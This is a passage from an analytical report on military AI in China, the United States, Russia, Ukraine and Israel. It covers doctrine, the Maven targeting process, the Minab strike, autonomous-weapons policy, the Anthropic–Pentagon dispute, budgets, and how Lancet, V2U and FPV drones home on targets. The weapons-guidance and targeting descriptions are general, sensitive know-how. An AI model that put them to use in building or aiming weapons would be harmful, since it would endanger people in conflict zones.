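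Much AI technology comes from civilian research, so both the leader and the latecomer can use it, and its openness doesn't favour the latecomer. PLA writers know this. Shi Haiming, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology who has promoted military AI, has also warned with colleagues that AI weapons could make a "hegemonic country" readier to intervene abroad. In April 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentary called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point", Liu Zhen reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. The commentary described it as the first war in which AI had played a part in the entire cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to assessment. By the PLA newspaper's own account, then, the United States used AI this way before China did. American export controls on advanced chips also make the technology less open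 to China, which weakens the case that openness will help it catch up.

The argument therefore depends mostly on how quickly China can adopt AI. China has large drone and self-driving vehicle industries to draw on, and its leaders have pushed the PLA towards AI for years. But buying equipment quickly is easier than learning to fight with it, and the PLA has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around this lack of experience, which may hide deeper problems in training and in cooperation between the services. The overtaking argument is a reasonable case for investing in AI, but it doesn't give good grounds for predicting that China will come out ahead. Liu also had an institutional reason to make the opportunity sound large, since he ran the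 body responsible for military technology.

### Is the PLA expecting too much?

Takagi compares the Chinese enthusiasts to Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist of the 1920s who thought bombers could win a war by terrorizing civilians. In the Second World War, no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and armies developed radar and anti-aircraft guns to stop the bombers. Takagi argues that war depends on too many things for any single invention to decide it, and that theories based on a single invention tend to fail.

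One writer in *PLA Daily* argues that AI might learn to predict future wars without studying past ones, as AlphaZero became the best Go player in the world by playing against itself, without studying human games. But Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, while in war the enemy hides and lies. Another writer suggests that new forms of war might make today's objections to AI irrelevant, as cars ended the problem of horse manure in London's streets in the early 20th century by replacing carriages. That is possible, but the same reasoning would excuse any weakness in any new weapon.

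Other PLA writers are much more cautious. They point out that reconnaissance produces large amounts of unlabelled data, that opponents mix in false information, and that methods which work for internet searches or self-driving cars may fail in battle. Wang and colleagues found similar worries in the later journals, including a shortage of data on undersea conditions and complex air combat. Two authors wrote that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" rather than lift it. Others warned of "information cocoons", in which officers overlook what the software does not show them, and of machine errors so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. Researchers propose filling the gaps in data with synthetic data from simulations, but a force that has not fought for decades may build those simulations on untested assumptions.

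The two surveys differ on how much attention Chinese writers pay to the risks. Takagi found *PLA Daily* writers warning that weapons could escape control and that fast-moving operations could escalate a crisis before politicians could respond. Wang and colleagues found little attention to either danger in material from 2024 and 2025. Their sample leaned towards technical journals, whose contributors were trying to make the technology work, so the difference may reflect the choice of publications more than a change in opinion.

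Wang and colleagues also judged that the AI of late 2025 was well suited to finding and classifying targets but too brittle for many tactical decisions, because it lacked a sound model of how the world works. AI has improved a great deal since then, so that judgement may already be out of date. But better models would not remove the PLA's shortage of combat data.

Takagi leaves open whether the PLA is wrong. Its writers are "deeply aware" of the dangers, and they often repeat that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. Takagi again cites the German victory of 1940. France had more and better tanks but used them to support infantry, while the Germans had been working out another way to fight since the 1920s, when tanks were still crude. China could likewise be right about AI before the technology is good enough to show it.

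### An unfinished theory

In 2021 Bassler and Noon reported that the PLA had adopted neither a definition of intelligentization nor a formal plan for it. They called the theorists' writings "not authoritative". Yet near the end of the article they wrote that "China believes it is racing toward AI-enabled future military dominance". They came very close to saying that China has declared this goal, but they inferred it from the hopes of individual theorists.

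The PLA has since given the idea more institutional support. In April 2024 it created an Information Support Force to run its networks, and China has promised an "intelligent military system" in its latest Five-Year Plan. *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) describes new Regulations on Military Theory Work that took effect in March 2026. They require the PLA to study the "winning mechanisms" of informatized and intelligentized war, meaning what causes one side to win. The PLA has not published the full text of the regulations.

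The PLA has ordered research into how intelligentized wars are won, which suggests that it has probably not settled the question. *PLA Daily* has complained of military theorists who choose their own topics, look for quick results and exaggerate them. Outside accounts are no clearer about the definition of intelligentization, which Wang and colleagues explain in their own words rather than quoting an official one. Tang infers from the early state of the reforms that the PLA probably has no clear plans to invade Taiwan in the next year or two. That inference is shaky, since governments have often gone to war with unfinished doctrine. Tang's advice to watch for new operational concepts is more useful. One candidate is "dissipative warfare", which emphasizes disorder more than the rate at which armies use up materiel. *PLA Daily* discussed it in 2023 and 2025, and again in March 2026 as a way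 to explain victory in intelligentized war.

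## How the United States pursues military AI

American officials have openly declared that they seek dominance in military AI, a goal that writers often attribute to China. In the Department of War (2026) AI strategy memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued orders under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) American forces have already used AI targeting software in a major war. Plans for mass-produced drones are less advanced, and most of the money for them depends on a bill that Congress seems unlikely to pass.

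### From "superiority" to "dominance"

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the effort that became the Third Offset strategy, with a memo seeking ways to "sustain and advance our military superiority". The first two "offsets" made up for the larger size of Soviet forces with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. The third relied on robotics, AI and people working closely with machines.

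Later Pentagon strategies used milder language. In the 2018 AI strategy, officials argued that the United States had to adopt AI to "maintain its strategic position, prevail on future battlefields" and protect the international order. The 2023 strategy was subtitled *Accelerating Decision Advantage*, which means understanding a battle and acting sooner than the enemy.

An executive order from President Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and Hegseth's 2026 memo quotes the order and applies that goal to war. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists the memo's main measures, including seven "Pace-Setting Projects", orders to share data across the department and more computing power. Hegseth called the change "a race" and told the armed forces to "build on" a lead he believes they already have, according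 to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He also promised to put the department's "full weight" behind military AI dominance, in a passage quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

In June 2026, Trump promised in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

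These texts carry a lot of authority because one comes from the president and the other from the head of the department. But neither Trump nor Hegseth defined the advantage or set a date for achieving it. "Dominance" may also be partly a brand, since the Pentagon has a Drone Dominance Program. Still, both men stated the goal explicitly, whereas readers have to infer China's goal from its texts. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused Washington of pursuing "absolute military superiority", and American officials' statements since then have made that accusation easier to support.

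### From a sensor image to a strike

Project Maven began as software for sorting drone video and grew into the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command program from the American software company Palantir. *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, and *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of CSET, describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system.

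The process starts with images and signals from satellites, drones and radars. Detection software marks objects that look like tanks or missile launchers, for example. The program shows them on a map with friendly forces and places that troops must not strike. An analyst compares a marked object with other intelligence and either dismisses it or nominates it as a target. The program can then suggest which available weapon to use against a nominated target. A commander with the authority to strike approves or refuses, and an approved order goes to the unit that fires. After the strike, staff use new images to judge the damage.

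People still decide whether an object is a target and whether to attack it, but the software greatly reduces the work around those decisions. Probasco reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting operation that had needed roughly 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision if they split the work evenly.

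Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on how often the software is wrong. Manson reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with worse results in snow. Image recognition has improved since 2024, so the gap may have closed. But better image recognition still can't detect that a correctly identified building is now used for something else.

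### AI in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each one. Staff can work in parallel, so fifty teams working around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets long before the war.

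One American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek described press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

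Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

These accounts may be compatible. If an old record listed the school as a military site, the software could have processed the record correctly and a person could have approved the strike because of the same error. The system's speed might still have contributed by leaving less time to notice the mistake, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did. It would take the Pentagon's records to establish who or what proposed the target, what warnings the staff saw and how long they had.

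The broader claim that AI was used in the war is much better supported. Just Security argues that AI automated or provided advice on steps before and after a weapon was fired. Most of the American debate about autonomous weapons concerns the weapon itself, so it can easily leave out those steps.

### Drones in large numbers

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of "attritable" drones, meaning drones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in numbers. By 2025 Replicator was "limping along", according to Defense One (2026). Members of Congress complained about its slow progress, and it had no permanent home or steady funding. In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG.

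DAWG tests drones and the software that coordinates them while both are still in development. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called it a "pathfinder" in a briefing covered by DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The Army, Navy and other services are to run many of the resulting programmes. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said at the same briefing that DAWG uses research money because drones now change within weeks and the Pentagon doesn't want to commit to one design. Research money can also buy finished drones, usually in smaller lots, so an analyst who counts only the procurement budget would miss some of the drones that American forces receive.

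Hegseth's new Autonomous Warfare Command is to be a four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the organizers plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones and not wasting costly missiles on cheap drones.

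Congress must pass a law to create a command of this kind. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar robotics command in its draft of the annual defence policy bill, so the idea has some support there. Without a law, the organizers believe Hegseth can delegate existing powers to the command. Delegation might be enough to coordinate the services' drones, but probably not to give the command the "service-like authorities" he wants.

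The Air Force's *collaborative combat aircraft* are jet drones that fly with crewed fighters. A pilot gives one a task, such as scouting ahead or carrying extra missiles, and its software handles the flying. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in 2025. Air Force leaders have aimed for a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, so losing one would cost far more than losing a Replicator drone. Whether the aircraft count as autonomous weapons will depend on whether the pilot must choose their targets.

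### The rule on autonomous weapons

American policy allows autonomous weapons but requires special approval for most of them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published rule, requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before troops use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

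The reviewers check that the weapon allows the required human judgment. They also check that it will finish its attack within the time and area its operators intend and, if it can't, will stop or ask for new instructions. Lawyers review the weapon twice. Before it enters service, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

This process doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It also doesn't apply to supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, or to autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but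 Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the earlier version of the directive, called the review "incredibly rigorous". Outsiders can't easily check this, because the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any particular weapon had gone through the review.

Just Security says the natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons. That seems too strong, since the directive sets out how officials can approve such weapons. The Pentagon could therefore have approved one in secret, though nothing public suggests it has. Just Security also says it knows of no reports that the United States has fielded any, which is useful evidence. It mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as a project that could eventually produce such a weapon.

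The directive, the best-known American rule on military AI, also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". That exemption presumably covers Maven, the best-known American military AI, when it only recommends targets to people. Other rules still apply, including the law of war and the orders that govern when troops may fire.

The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. Trump's June memorandum also requires a review every year. The Senate committee's draft would put much of the existing policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require a way for operators to intervene or stop a weapon, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also forbid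 using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for much of the testing. In the same year's budget request, the administration proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds. If Congress accepted both the draft and the cut, the office would have to enforce a stricter standard with far fewer people.

### The dispute with Anthropic

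Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) instead describes the dispute as beginning when Anthropic asked for assurances and the government refused any restrictions. The two accounts differ on who was trying to change the terms, though not on what each side wanted.

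The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The label is intended for suppliers whose products an enemy could use to spy on or sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

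The government is reasonably concerned about control, because a commander can't rely on a targeting system that its maker can change or switch off in the middle of an operation. Trump's June memorandum extended this concern to all AI suppliers. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. It allows waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that observers largely consider the termination clause a response to the Anthropic dispute.

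The government could have protected itself by rejecting Anthropic's terms and buying from another company. It went further and labelled Anthropic a security risk, which is why the finding of retaliation matters. Suppliers have refused military work before without being treated as security risks. Google let its Maven contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, and other companies took over the work.

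"Any lawful use" is also a broad condition, because Directive 3000.09 is department policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress. A use that the directive restricts today could therefore be lawful under a later version. Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons was stricter than the directive, which permits them after review. If Congress turned the Senate committee's draft into law, "any lawful use" would allow somewhat fewer uses, and the Pentagon could not reverse that on its own.

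### What the budget lines count

The Pentagon publishes far more about its spending than the PLA does, but it has no single, stable budget line for AI and autonomy. In its fiscal 2024 budget overview, it requested about $1.8 billion for AI. That figure covers work that officials identified as AI, not all spending on drones or autonomous weapons, and it probably leaves out much of the software in larger programmes such as fighters and missiles. Outsiders can't tell how much classified work it omits.

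For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. A senior official told reporters in June 2025 that $9.4 billion of this, about 70 per cent, was for aerial vehicles, including drones flown remotely by human pilots. The total excludes another $3.1 billion for defences against drones. It is not directly comparable with the $1.8 billion AI budget line, which covers different things.

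The fiscal 2027 request is harder to interpret. DefenseScoop reported that it included more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons. Of this, $53.6 billion was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (contested logistics means supplying forces under attack). Another $21 billion was for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as collaborative combat aircraft. The "autonomy" line therefore includes some logistics spending but excludes these jet drones, which are among the most sophisticated uncrewed aircraft in the budget.

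A research budget document lists up to $54.6 billion for DAWG alone, compared with the $225.9 million it received in fiscal 2026. Much of this increase of more than 24,000 per cent seems to come from reorganization. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance, and brings them under coordinated oversight for the first time. The request is about four times the earlier $13.4 billion, which is a better baseline. This comparison is still rough because the categories changed between the two years.

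Most of the money requested for the DAWG may never arrive. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that it relied on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, on top of $1.15 trillion in ordinary funding. Senate appropriators already doubted the plan in June (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). The House kept the plan possible in July by passing a budget blueprint along with its own Pentagon funding bill (McDaniel, 2026, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*). By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

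The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a much smaller sum in its regular spending bill. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, which the summary calls the "Defense Autonomous Working Group", and an additional $2 billion for a counter-drone task force. In the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators argued that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve their goals. The $6.2 billion may not include every drone in the services' own accounts, so subtracting it from the request would not reliably show the size of any cut.

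| Budget line | Sum | Status | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, fiscal 2024 | About $1.8 billion | Requested | Drones as such, and probably much AI inside larger weapons |
| Autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Requested | Counter-drone systems |
| DAWG, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Received | Drone programmes run by the services |
| Autonomy, drones and contested logistics, fiscal 2027 | $53.6 billion | Requested, mostly through reconciliation | Collaborative combat aircraft and counter-drone systems |
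| Drones and counter-drone systems, fiscal 2027 | $6.2 billion | Proposed by a Senate committee | Possibly drones in the services' existing accounts |

Congress has provided only the smallest sum in the table. That sum badly understates American spending on drones, because the services buy most of theirs through other accounts. The $53.6 billion overstates it, because that money depends on a bill that is unlikely to pass. Comparing the $53.6 billion with an estimate of what China has already spent would treat planned spending as actual spending.

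## How Russia, Ukraine and other states pursue military AI

Outside the United States and China, the states with the most practical experience of military AI gained it in war. Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones since 2022, and Israel used targeting software in Gaza. France and Israel have said they want to be among the world's leaders in the field, while Britain and India have set more limited aims. Writers often describe Russia as seeking to rule the world through AI, mostly because of one remark President Vladimir Putin made to schoolchildren.

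### Putin's remark about ruling the world

Putin made the remark on 1 September 2017 at a national "open lesson" for the start of the school year, an event more like a careers talk than a defence speech. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) says that more than a million children were expected to watch online. The lesson included videos about nuclear icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine.

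Putin said in 2017 that AI was the future "not only for Russia, but for all humankind", and that whoever led in it would become "the ruler of the world". He did not say that Russia would be the leader. According to AAP's *Putin* (2017), he added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how with other nations. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) noted that some outlets reported the remark as a Russian plan to take over the world. The Associated Press's more careful *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) also paraphrased him as saying that the winner would "dominate the world". As with Xi Jinping's speeches, the word "dominate" came from an English summary.

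Russia could easily offer to share its AI technology because it was well behind the United States and China and had little that either would have wanted. It also had reason to oppose a monopoly that it had no prospect of holding itself. Putin has kept to that position, though. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he warned against a Western monopoly in AI and promised a more ambitious Russian strategy, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*.

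In the same lesson, Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a country whose drones had been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender". Both armies in Ukraine have lost enormous numbers of drones, but they have built more instead of surrendering, and infantry still hold the ground.

### The plan for 30 per cent of combat power

In 2017, Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan wrote in a study for Harvard's Belfer Center that Russia's Military Industrial Committee had approved a plan for remotely controlled and autonomous robots to provide 30 per cent of the country's combat power by 2030. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, has instead given the goal as 30 per cent of military equipment by 2025. Allen and Chan's version includes remotely controlled machines, so Russia could meet it without fielding any autonomous weapons.

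Planners at the time were thinking largely of ground robots, which performed badly. The best known, the Uran-9, is a small uncrewed tank with a cannon and anti-tank missiles. Russia tried it in Syria in 2018, and a Russian military researcher later reported that operators could control it only from a few hundred metres away, repeatedly lost contact with it and could not fire accurately while it moved. Russian troops have since used smaller ground robots in Ukraine, mainly to carry supplies and wounded soldiers and occasionally to attack.

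Cheap flying drones succeeded instead. Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. If combat power means the share of damage that uncrewed weapons cause, Russia may already have passed 30 per cent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London research institute, estimated in February 2025 that Ukraine's small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Russian drones would need to do only half as well to reach the target. But human pilots steer most of these drones, and the share would be tiny if it included only machines that choose their own targets. Russia has not published a definition of combat power that would show which measure applies, so the 30 per cent target is a poor guide to how far its army has automated.

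### How the Lancet and V2U find their targets

The Lancet-3 is a Russian loitering munition from ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the arms maker Kalashnikov. It weighs about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) and can hit vehicles up to 30 miles (48 kilometres) away. A separate reconnaissance drone usually finds the target. An operator then flies the Lancet towards it, watching through the munition's camera, and marks the target on a screen. Tracking software can then keep the Lancet pointed at the marked object.

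Tracking of this kind follows a pattern in the image and may not identify the object. SOFX, a news site on special operations, describes a case in which a Lancet's lock slid from a vehicle to a pile of debris. In later videos, the operator's display named vehicle types, where earlier videos had shown only a generic "target lock". That suggests that newer Lancets carry software trained to recognize vehicles. SOFX adds that this could let the munition select targets without a person. That is possible, but the labels show only that the software can classify objects in the camera image, and they would also help a human operator choose a target.

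ZALA's director, Aleksandr Zakharov, denied in a July 2023 television interview that the Lancet uses AI and attributed its behaviour to "specific algorithms", according to Noticias de Israel. His denial depends on a narrow meaning of AI. Downed Lancets contained a Jetson TX2, a small computer that a purely radio-controlled bomb would hardly need. The American company Nvidia sells it for running image-recognition software on robots and drones.

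The V2U is newer and probably more autonomous. According to SMG Conferences, a company that runs defence events, Russian forces began using it much more in May 2025, and it carries a 3.5-kilogram payload for up to an hour. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service claims the drone selects its own targets.

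The V2U also seems to navigate without relying on satellites. It has only one GPS module, probably because Ukrainian jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. Ukrainian intelligence believes the drone compares its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain. An operator can still fly it over the mobile phone network, through a modem with a Ukrainian carrier's SIM card, Ukrainian News reported. Because the V2U can hunt for targets either on its own or under an operator's control, the wreckage does not show which mode it was in when it crashed.

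The evidence about the V2U's parts is stronger than the evidence about its behaviour. Anyone who recovers one can read the labels on its chips, but investigators would need its software or a record of the flight to show that it chose a target. Ukraine also has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as alarming. The SMG summary of the Ukrainian findings is more cautious than the headline claim and says only "automatic targeting possible".

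Both munitions depend on foreign electronics.

| Munition | Computer for image processing | Other foreign parts |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | Nvidia Jetson TX2 (American design) | Numerous Western components |
| V2U | Chinese Leetop A203 with an Nvidia Jetson Orin | Intel wireless adapter, Sony image sensor, mostly Chinese parts elsewhere |

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies weapons proliferation, found that the Russian and Iranian drones used against Ukraine rely on some electronics that only Western companies make. A later Ukrainian disclosure, reported in Defence Matters' *Ukraine intelligence exposes internals of Russian Lancet and Scalpel loitering munitions*, again pointed to Jetson hardware. The Orin is two generations newer than the TX2, so sanctions evidently have not stopped Russia from getting better chips. These cheap commercial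 modules are sold in large numbers for factory robots and cameras, so a dealer in a third country can buy them without attracting much attention. Some of the V2U's parts are even harder to trace, such as its modem, which has Russian markings on Chinese electronics.

### What Russia's budget shows

On 30 November 2026 Putin signed a three-year budget that gives the military 17.1 trillion roubles in 2027, more than in any earlier year of the war, according to Meduza's *Putin signs Russia's 2027–2029 budget, which allocates a record 17.1 trillion rubles* (2026). That is about $203 billion at the rate used in Reuters' *Russia raises 2027 military spending by 27%, budget documents show* (2026). The government had previously planned 13.5 trillion for 2027. Under the draft budget, military spending would then fall to 16.3 trillion by 2029 as more went to internal security, according to Großwald's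 *Russia's Draft 2027 Budget Puts National Defence at RUB 17.1 Trillion* (2026).

There is little reason to trust the planned decline. The government also planned a cut for 2026, from 13.5 trillion roubles to about 13 trillion, but by October Bloomberg's sources said spending could approach 17 trillion. If they are right, the "record" for 2027 roughly matches this year's spending. The German research institute SWP found that military spending in the first half of 2026 was 10.7 trillion roubles, 30 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the full-year total would exceed 21 trillion, so either SWP counts more than Bloomberg's sources did or the government pays many of its bills early in the year.

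SIPRI's totals are larger than the budget's "national defence" heading because they include military spending from elsewhere in the budget. SIPRI's *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026) put Russian military spending in 2025 at about 16 trillion roubles, or 7.5 per cent of GDP, compared with the 13.5 trillion that the government had budgeted for defence. After inflation, spending grew by about 6 per cent in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2024. SIPRI's October 2026 analysis of the draft budget for 2027 to 2029 put planned military spending in 2027 at about $242 billion, roughly a fifth more than the defence heading alone, with a fall in the years after. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, estimated a higher total for 2025 of about €250 billion, or a tenth of Russia's GDP, which it said was 66 per cent above the official figure.

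Secrecy explains much of this disagreement. The draft budget for 2026 classified 84 per cent of defence spending, according to Korsunskaya, who covers Russian public finance for Reuters. That leaves about 2 trillion of 13 trillion roubles open to inspection. The share for 2027 is probably similar, since the war that prompted the secrecy continues. Classified spending has also grown across the whole budget. It reached 22.6 per cent of federal spending in 2023, above the pre-war record of 21.7 per cent, and a study covered by The Moscow Times (2026) found that it rose to a post-Soviet high in 2025, mainly because of defence.

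Outsiders can estimate Russia's total classified spending by subtracting the unclassified items from the overall figure the government publishes. They can't use this method to find what Russia spends on drones or AI, because the classified total also includes pay, shells and everything else that is secret. Any precise figure for Russian spending on military AI therefore comes from something other than the budget.

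### Homing drones in Ukraine

Ukraine uses AI in weapons mainly to guide drones through the last few hundred metres of flight. Most of its attack drones are *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers using video goggles. The radio link often fails near the target because jammers are common there and hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

*Terminal guidance* takes over at that point. While the picture is still clear, the pilot places a box around the target on the screen. A small computer on the drone stores how the target looks, searches for that shape in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre, even if the link drops. Simple versions can lose a target that drives behind a tree, or drift to something else, as the Lancet did. Better versions recognize the kind of object and can find the target again.

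Autonomous navigation can make FPV drones much more likely to hit their targets. Watling and Reynolds reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven ordinary drones for each hit, but fewer than two with autonomous navigation. These figures come partly from developers and well-equipped units, so the average success rate across the front is probably lower.

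Yet homing drones were rare for a long time. According to Bondar, Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, out of roughly 2 million. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion said it would supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth nearly $50 million, or about $1,500 per kit. An ordinary FPV drone costs less than half that. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by flying drones that unwind a spool of optical fibre behind them. The cable limits the drone's range and snags on trees, but it gives the human pilot a clear picture all the way to the target.

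CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes other Ukrainian AI software that improves particular functions, such as analysing drone footage, tracking targets and navigating, without making the whole system autonomous. Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy, and its armed forces use "autonomous systems" and "unmanned systems" interchangeably. A Ukrainian announcement of thousands of new autonomous systems may therefore refer to manually piloted drones.

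### Delta and the number of drones

Delta, Ukraine's counterpart to the American Maven Smart System, is a shared digital map that began as a project of volunteers and army officers. In August 2025 the defence ministry announced its adoption throughout the armed forces. The map combines information from drones, satellites, ground sensors and informants. A soldier with a tablet can see enemy positions that another unit found minutes earlier, watch live drone video and pass a target to whoever is best placed to hit it. An image-recognition program called Avengers scans the video for vehicles. The ministry has said that Avengers detects about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, though this figure could presumably count the same vehicle more than once.

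Analysts still confirm that an object marked by the software is real and worth attacking, commanders decide who strikes it, and a pilot normally flies the drone and picks the target. With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself at the end of the flight. Once the link fails, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack, even if a civilian walks into view in the last seconds.

The scale of Ukraine's drone industry is easier to exaggerate than it looks, because officials publish several kinds of figures:

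| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2.2 million | Drones of all kinds made in the year |
| October 2024 | 4 million a year | What industry could make, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky |
| March 2025 | About 4.5 million | FPV drones the defence ministry planned to buy in 2025 |

The ministry set aside more than $2.6 billion for that last purchase, or about $580 a drone. Ukraine's total military spending in 2025 was $84.1 billion, equal to 40 per cent of its GDP, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). FPV drones would have taken about 3 per cent of that spending, while small drones as a whole were causing most of Russia's equipment losses. Mines and artillery contributed to those losses by slowing vehicles down and making them easier to hit. Even so, an analyst who judged Ukraine's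 drone force by its share of the budget would have badly underrated it.

### Israel

Israel has the most ambitious stated aim of the smaller powers. In May 2023 Eyal Zamir, then the defence ministry's top official and now chief of the general staff, said the mission was to make Israel an "AI superpower", one of very few in the world.

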